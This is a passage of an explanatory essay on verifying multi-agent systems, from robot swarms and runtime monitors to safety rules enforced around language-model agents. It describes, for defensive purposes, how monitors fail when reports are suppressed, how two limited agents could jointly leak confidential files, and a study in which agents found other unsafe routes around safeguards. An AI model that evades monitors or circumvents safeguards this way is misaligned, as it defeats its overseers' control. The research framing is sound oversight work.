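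These bounds also apply only to the simulator. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues compared simulations with real robots. Five robots fetched items in a model cloakroom 3.7 metres square and had to stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built a probabilistic model of the swarm from the simulation data and checked about 55 properties of it.

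The robots entered the forbidden zone in both simulators and in reality. On average, robots occupied it for 46 seconds per trial in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds in reality. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 11 seconds in the simulation and 44 seconds in reality. The simulation revealed the fault but underestimated how long it lasted, though averages from so few trials are rough. The cloakroom service is meant for events with up to 10,000 guests, which would presumably need far more than five robots.

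### Watching a single run

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes it as an automaton that reads a run step by step and outputs "true", "false" or "?".

Consider the rule that every vehicle must stop at the line before it enters an intersection. Sifakis and Harel describe two steps for turning such a rule into a monitor. The first replaces "every vehicle" with a list of the vehicles present, so three vehicles give three conditions. The second turns the conditions into a finite automaton. For one vehicle, three states are enough:

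- **Not stopped:** If the vehicle stops at the line, the automaton moves to Stopped. If the vehicle enters the intersection, it moves to Violation.
- **Stopped:** When the vehicle has crossed the intersection, the automaton returns to Not stopped.
- **Violation:** The automaton outputs "false" and stays in this state.

The monitor can start another copy of the automaton when another vehicle arrives. A rule about pairs of vehicles needs more copies, up to 499,500 for 1,000 vehicles, but the number is always finite.

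The monitor checks only the part of one run that has already happened, at one system size, so it avoids the undecidability of parameterised verification, which must cover every run at every size. It does not need a model of the agents, but without one it cannot rule out future violations. For the stopping rule, it outputs "?" until a vehicle breaks the rule, and it never outputs "true".

Bollig's classification shows which final verdicts are possible if the monitor has no model of the system:

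| Property | Possible final verdict |
|---|---|
| p is always true | False |
| p is true at some time | True |
| p is true infinitely often | None |
| From some time on, p is always true | None |

For the last two properties, and for "every waiting vehicle eventually crosses", any finite run could continue in a way that satisfies or violates the property. Designers can instead set a deadline, such as "every waiting vehicle crosses within five minutes", and a finite run can then show a violation.

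### Agents spread over a wide area

Monitoring each agent separately may miss violations that involve several agents, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) points out for robot swarms. Suppose four drones may send a combined total of at most 100 radio messages a minute. If each sends 30, they break the limit, but a monitor that sees only one drone's messages can't detect this.

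A central monitor can add up the messages, but only if it receives every drone's report. Suppose three drones report 30 messages each and nothing arrives from the fourth. The fourth may have sent no messages, or it may have sent 30 and its report got lost. The monitor receives the same reports in both cases, so any definite answer is wrong in one of them. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) generalised this argument in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, proving that if an adversary can suppress reports, no monitor for such properties can always be correct, always give a definite answer and always meet its deadlines.

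Their own protocol sometimes answers "unknown". Each agent numbers its reports and regularly sends the highest number it has used, so a gap in the numbers reveals a lost report and a missing update reveals a silent agent. The researchers tested three kinds of monitoring on nine violations in a swarm of four robots. Monitors on the individual robots gave a false all-clear all nine times, an ordinary central monitor did so three times, and the new protocol never did. In a further test that included a lost report and a jammed robot, the protocol answered "unknown" at 26 of 69 checks.

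The monitor also needs a record of which agents belong to the system. If a robot that watches one area falls silent, it may have left, or it may still be watching while someone jams its radio. When the monitor treated silent robots as gone and ignored their areas, it gave 24 false all-clears. When it treated them as still present, it left 27 checks unresolved that a record of departures would have settled. Both problems disappeared when robots reported joining and leaving through the same numbered messages.

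Clock errors also make monitoring harder. If each vehicle's clock may be wrong by 0.05 seconds, events with timestamps up to 0.1 seconds apart may have happened at the same moment. Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, developed a monitor that accounts for all the possible timings. It kept up with 57 agents when checking a condition on a single moment, but with only 9 and 6 agents when checking two properties that involved time intervals.

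Monitoring can also slow down as a swarm grows. In *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026), checking the length of the communication chains leading to a single agent took 17 milliseconds per time step with 30 agents and 142 milliseconds with 50. Checking the chains to every agent would multiply the time by roughly the number of agents.

Sometimes a property splits into parts that separate monitors can check. Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, divided the surveillance area into regions and computed a small invariant for each. If the regions meet certain independence assumptions, checking all the small invariants gives the same result as checking one invariant for the whole area. The radio limit does not split this way, because how much one drone may send depends on what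 the others are sending.

### Handing control to a trusted system

A monitor can prevent harm only if something acts on its alarm. In runtime assurance, which extends an older design called Simplex, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and switches to a trusted controller when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the trusted controller does not have to do everything the untrusted one can. In a car, for example, it might only brake.

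The monitor must raise the alarm while the trusted controller can still prevent the accident. The rear car in the earlier two-car example needed 33.1 m to stop from 15 m/s. If the monitor checks only once a second, the car may accelerate before the next check, so the monitor must switch to the trusted controller whenever the car has less than 61.3 m of clear road. With ten checks a second, the threshold falls to 35.7 m.

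More complicated systems need approximate switching rules. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) observes that some of these rules take little computation, but their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the underlying safety calculations and can be very cautious. An overly cautious rule unnecessarily takes control away from the better controller.

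*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent its own monitor and trusted controller. A configuration is recoverable if the trusted controllers can keep the agents safe from then on. An agent's monitor switches to the trusted controller if the worst possible actions could make the configuration unrecoverable within one time step. It switches back only when such actions could not make the configuration unrecoverable within several steps.

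Mehmood and colleagues proved that if all agents follow this design and start in a recoverable configuration, the whole system stays safe. The proof holds for any number of agents because it deals with each agent and each pair of neighbours. It assumes that agents accurately sense their neighbours' positions and speeds. The trusted controller must also find an action that is safe with respect to all neighbours at once, which may be harder in a dense crowd.

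If the fleet has no fixed size, runtime assurance still needs a proof that holds for every number of agents. The proof can ignore the untrusted controller, but it must cover the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller. Sifakis and Harel also say that the trusted parts need a model and proper validation.

An action that is safe for one agent can cause trouble when many agents take it together. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic during the San Francisco power cut. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

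## Do the results apply to neural networks and language-model agents?

Most of the agents in the earlier proofs have finitely many local states and cannot measure time. Real agents may measure time, store account numbers or use a neural network to choose their actions. These features can give even a single agent infinitely many possible states, so verification can become undecidable for a fixed number of agents too.

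### Agents with clocks

*Parametric disjunctive timed networks* (André, Jacobs and Lefaucheux, 2026) studies agents that have clocks and communicate only through "some" guards. A clock measures the time since an agent last reset it. Earlier work had shown that safety is decidable for any number of such agents, with any number of clocks, if the designer has fixed all the time limits. André and colleagues consider designs in which some limits are still unknown, and ask whether an agent can reach an error state for some choice of these limits and some number of agents.

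In their example, agents read data from a channel. An agent that is still reading can enter an error state if its clock has passed a limit p and another agent has already finished. With p = 1, three agents are enough to cause the error.

Since p can be arbitrarily large, three agents with one clock each can simulate a two-counter machine. One agent keeps time by starting a new round every p time units. At the start of each round, the clocks of the other two agents show the values of the two counters. An agent preserves its value by resetting its clock at p, and adds one by resetting it at p − 1. For example, to add one to 3 when p = 10, the agent resets its clock after 6 time units, when it shows 9. The round ends 4 units later, when the clock shows 4. A counter is zero if its clock shows 0 at the start of a round. The agents can reach the halt state for some p if and only if the machine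 halts.

André and colleagues proved that the problem is undecidable for three agents and for every larger fixed number. But it is decidable when the number of agents is unknown, provided that each has only one clock and may stay in any state indefinitely. The simulation used to prove undecidability requires agents to check that the timekeeper is currently in a certain state. If there are spare agents, one of them can wait in that state forever, so the others can no longer use the check to tell when a round ends. With exactly three agents, the simulation stops if one of them stays behind.

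The problem also becomes undecidable for an unknown number of agents if they must leave certain states within a time limit, because spare agents can then no longer wait in those states. It is also undecidable whether all agents can reach a final state together, because an agent that stays behind never reaches that state.

### Agents with data

Agents may also store data, such as account numbers, in registers. In the model of *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data*, agents can copy values between their own registers and shared ones, check whether two values are equal, and pick new values. Checking whether some agent can reach an error state is PSPACE-complete if agents may pick any value, including one already in use, but undecidable if every new value must be fresh, meaning that it has never occurred before.

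Fresh values let agents choose a leader. Both shared registers start at 0, and each candidate picks a fresh value as its identity. A candidate takes four steps, and gets stuck if a check fails:

1. It checks that the first shared register is 0, then writes its identity there.
2. It checks that the second shared register is 0, then sets it to 1.
3. It checks that the first register still contains its identity.
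4. It becomes the leader.

Several candidates may pass the first check before any of them writes, but only the last one to write can still find its identity there. A candidate that writes after the leader has passed the final check finds the second register at 1 and gets stuck. If identities did not have to be fresh, two candidates could pick the same one and both become leader.

The leader then runs a program, while the other agents form a chain that stores a queue of messages. A finite-state program with an unlimited queue can simulate any computer. Identities therefore make verification undecidable here, as they do for agents that begin with different numbers. Ordinary software often creates such identities, for example by giving each request or session its own number.

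| Agents | Can some number of agents bring one of them into an error state? |
|---|---|
| Clocks and "some" guards, all time limits known | Decidable |
| The same with one clock each and unknown time limits, no duty to leave a state | Decidable |
| The same with a duty to leave some states in time | Undecidable |
| Registers, new values may repeat | PSPACE-complete |
| Registers, new values must be fresh | Undecidable with two shared registers and two per agent |
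| The same with only one shared register | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with only one register per agent | Decidable, but not in primitive recursive time |

### Describing every agent with one formula

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) represents agents using arrays of unlimited length, with one array for each variable and one position for each agent. A formula such as "some position contains the value *target*" therefore describes infinitely many configurations at once. The method searches backwards from the error, as for broadcast protocols, but uses formulas instead of minimal configurations. At each stage, an SMT solver, a program like Z3 that decides whether a formula can be true, checks whether the search is finished.

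The search may never end, but Felli and colleagues show that it always ends if the rules for actions and the description of the error satisfy a condition they call locality. A designer can check this condition from the form of the formulas, without first finding a cutoff.

In one example, an unknown number of robots attack a position defended by a cannon and must pass through one of two waypoints. The cannon keeps one waypoint closed with an electromagnetic pulse and fires at any robots that reach the other. Snow may also block some paths, and the verification covers every possible snow pattern.

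The defence is safe against any number of attackers if a shot destroys every robot at the waypoint. If a shot is certain to destroy only one, two robots that arrive together can defeat the defence, because one may survive and reach the target. These cases correspond to two common ways of modelling joint actions, in which either every agent that can take part does so or only some do. Someone who verifies the design using the wrong kind of joint action could therefore approve an unsafe design.

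### Why one neural network is enough

A neural network can make verification undecidable even with a single agent. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent without memory whose network repeatedly reads the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. The network consists of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise.

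Their undecidability proof stores the tape of a Turing machine in two numbers between 0 and 1, one for each side of the machine's head. Each decimal digit is a symbol on the tape, so 0.121 represents the symbols 1, 2 and 1. To remove the first symbol, the system multiplies by 10 and subtracts the whole part, which leaves 0.21. To put a 2 in front, it adds 2 and divides by 10, which gives 0.221.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) objects that no ReLU network can compute the whole part of a number, because a network's output changes continuously while the whole part jumps. This is true for arbitrary numbers, but it probably does not invalidate the proof. The tape contains only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so after multiplication by 10 the number never lies between 0.23 and 1 or between 1.23 and 2. The network's output can rise gradually across these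 gaps and still be correct for every number that occurs.

Hosseini and colleagues prove undecidability differently, using the known result that recurrent networks, which have a memory, can simulate any Turing machine. This proof also requires numbers with unlimited precision. A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a fixed number of recurrent-network agents running on real computers, in an environment with finitely many states, form a finite-state system.

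### Proofs about neural agents

Verification is decidable, even with unlimited precision, if the property concerns only a fixed number of steps and simple linear rules also describe the environment. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once we know which neurons are on, the network is a set of linear equations. A solver can search the finitely many on-off patterns over a fixed number of steps, for example ten. For bounded branching-time properties, Akintunde and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-hard and that exponential time is enough to check a suitable proof of a violation.

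Inductive invariants can also prove some properties for runs of any length. In one example from Hosseini and colleagues, a network receives two inputs between 0 and 1, called x₁ and x₂, and remembers a number z that starts at 0. Writing ReLU(a) for the larger of a and 0, the network updates z as follows:

new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z)

A quick method bounds the two inner terms separately. The first is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so as far as this method can tell, z could grow by 1 at each step. The method can therefore prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. However, the two terms depend on the same inputs, and the first is never larger than the second. If z is 0, it therefore stays 0, so "z = 0" is an inductive invariant and z never exceeds 2, however long the network runs.

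Hosseini and colleagues proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. Each check of this network took less than 12 seconds. A network with one layer of 16 failed every check, and some checks on a network with one layer of 32 exceeded the 10,000-second limit. The researchers replaced the curved functions in the physics with piecewise-linear ones, so the proof applies only to this approximation of the original simulation.

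They also tested teams of two and four agents that had to spread out over landmarks. They checked up to nine steps, and the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

### Any number of neural agents

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues) introduced agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network but choose actions by ordinary program rules. In 2024, *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell) extended this model to an unlimited number of identical agents.

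Each agent can observe which actions the others took, but not who took them or how many did. One abstract agent can therefore represent all agents that the property does not mention. It records only which local states are occupied and which actions occur, much like the occupied-or-empty method for finite-state agents. If a property must hold on every run of up to k steps, checking this abstract system and one ordinary system determines whether it does for every number of agents. If the property mentions two agents, for example, the ordinary system has two agents.

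The properties must cover a fixed number of steps, because verification over an unbounded number of steps is already undecidable for a single neural agent. The number of agents has no limit.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a colony needs a guard. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent that guards loses 2 points. An agent that rests gains 1 point if another agent is guarding, but loses 3 if nobody is. A neural network determines whether an agent volunteers, and a volunteer may then guard or rest.

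They first asked whether any two agents in the colony can both stay alive. Two agents on their own can survive two steps by taking turns guarding, but both then have 2 points, so whichever guards next dies. If neither guards, both die. Using the tool, they found that a colony needs at least three agents for any two to stay alive over three, four or five steps. With three agents taking turns, each has two steps to recover after guarding.

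A stronger property, that the agents survive whatever the volunteers choose, fails after one step in a colony of any size, because all the volunteers can rest, and everyone's health then falls from 3 to 0.

| Test | Number of agents | Network | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a colony | Any | Two hidden layers of 4 neurons | Up to 5, with some timeouts |
| Spreading out over landmarks | 2 and 4 | Two recurrent layers of 8 neurons | Up to 9 |
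| Landing a spacecraft | 1 | Two recurrent layers of 32 neurons | Up to 10 |
| Balancing a pole | 1 | Two recurrent layers of 16 neurons | Unlimited |

Language models have billions of weights, so these methods would have to handle vastly larger networks before they could prove anything comparable about one.

### Is a language-model agent finite-state?

A language model reads a text, called its context, and produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If its weights are fixed and its context has a maximum length, it has finitely many possible contexts, about 10^500,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 100,000 tokens. A fixed team of such models is also a finite-state system if they interact only by exchanging messages of limited length and there is a limit on how many messages can wait for delivery. Verifying the team is then decidable in principle,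 though no computer could list all its configurations.

This changes if a model can use external memory. Suppose an agent has two files and a list of instructions for a two-counter machine. The number of lines in each file is the value of one counter. The agent can add a line, delete a line or check whether a file is empty. At each step, its context needs to contain only the instructions, the number of the current instruction and the result of the last file operation. If the files can grow without limit and the agent follows the instructions without error, it can run any program. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every list of instructions, whether the agent will reach the last instruction.

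A real disk is finite, but one terabyte can hold 2 to the power 8 trillion different contents. As with fleets of limited size, the limit makes the problem decidable, but there are too many cases to check them all. A proof that holds for any disk size is more useful, and the unlimited model describes what such a proof must cover.

Agents that can create more agents may also make the system unbounded. If agents are anonymous and can all interact, creating more of them does not make it harder to decide whether an error is reachable. But language-model agents usually have names or session numbers and can send messages to a specific agent, so they can form chains and store counters in them, as other agents with identities can.

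Language models usually pick each token at random according to calculated probabilities, and the standard method never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A model could therefore produce any text that fits within its length limit. The statement "the model never writes this sentence" is then false for almost every sentence, and proving it false is not useful, so we have to ask how likely the model is to write a text. When we verify the software around the model, we can assume that the model may write anything and prove that the system still stays safe.

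### Proving the rules around the model

Suppose n coding agents work on the same program, and only one may merge changes at a time. The software around the models can enforce this with the token ring from the earlier proof of mutual exclusion. To do so, the software records which agent holds the token and rejects a merge by any other agent, whatever that agent writes. The proof allows an agent to request access or finish at any time, so it holds for any number of models and any choices they make.

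The proof assumes that all merges go through this software and that the software follows the protocol. The proof does not show that the merged code is correct. It also does not guarantee progress, because a model may never finish its merge. The software can cancel a merge that exceeds a time limit and then pass the token on.

Similar proofs can work for rules about creating agents. If the software gives a new agent only permissions that its creator has, no agent ever has a permission that the first agent lacked. This is true at the start and stays true each time an agent is created, so the proof works for any number of agents. If the software also refuses to create an agent when 50 are active, there are never more than 50 active agents.

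Limiting each agent's permissions does not always guarantee a property of the whole system. Suppose one agent may read confidential files but not send email, while another may send email but not read the files. The first can tell the second what the files contain, and the second can email that information out, without either exceeding its permissions.

The software can prevent this by marking every agent that may have confidential information. It follows four rules:

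- An agent that reads a confidential file becomes marked.
- An agent that receives a message from a marked agent becomes marked, and so does an agent that a marked agent creates.
- A shared file becomes confidential when a marked agent writes to it.
- A marked agent cannot send anything outside the system.

The inductive invariant is that every agent with confidential information is marked and every file with such information counts as confidential. If these are the only ways information can move, each step preserves the invariant, for any number of agents and whatever the models write. But marks spread even when a message contains nothing confidential, so after a while most agents may be unable to send even a harmless email.

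### What researchers have checked so far

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour by language-model agents. One tool it covers, AgentVerify, places the model inside a finite-state machine and treats the model as an oracle that may give any answer. The merge example separates the model from its surroundings in the same way. The review rates the evidence for AgentVerify as having a high risk of bias, a rating it uses for early studies with narrow or weak evaluations.

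The survey defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property as a temporal-logic formula about that sequence. One such property is that a user must log in before an agent retrieves the user's data. Checking a given plan is easy, but the result, like a runtime monitor's verdict, doesn't cover other plans the agent might produce.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also checks individual runs, using software that monitors negotiating agents' messages. Its authors say they know of no earlier work that applied formal multi-agent verification to whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol.

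According to Dantas and colleagues, no system yet formally guarantees that an agent's plan for a whole task is safe. They consider specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. Newer models may do much better, but they could still produce a translation that is valid in form but wrong in meaning, and a correct proof would then establish the wrong property.

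Preventing individual unsafe actions may also leave an agent unable to do its job. In one study in the survey, the safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often found other unsafe ways to reach the same goal. Dantas and colleagues note that this finding comes from a single study.

### When the proof relies on what models say

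Some global properties depend on the models' judgment. Suppose three agents review each change to a program, and the software merges it only if at least two approve. If at most one reviewer wrongly approves a faulty change, the software never merges it. This is a valid proof about the protocol, but it does not show how often the assumption is true.

If each of three reviewers wrongly approves 1% of faulty changes, and their errors are independent, at least two of them approve about 0.03% of faulty changes. But if all three are copies of one model with the same instructions, they may make the same mistakes. In the worst case, all the copies approve the same 1% of faulty changes, so the extra reviewers add no protection, no matter how many there are.

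Copies of a model that have the same context and always choose the most likely token can also block one another, like the four vehicles at the intersection. Random choices or different names can break the deadlock, but different names alone do not make the reviewers' errors independent. To justify assuming independence, someone has to measure how often the reviewers fail on the same changes.
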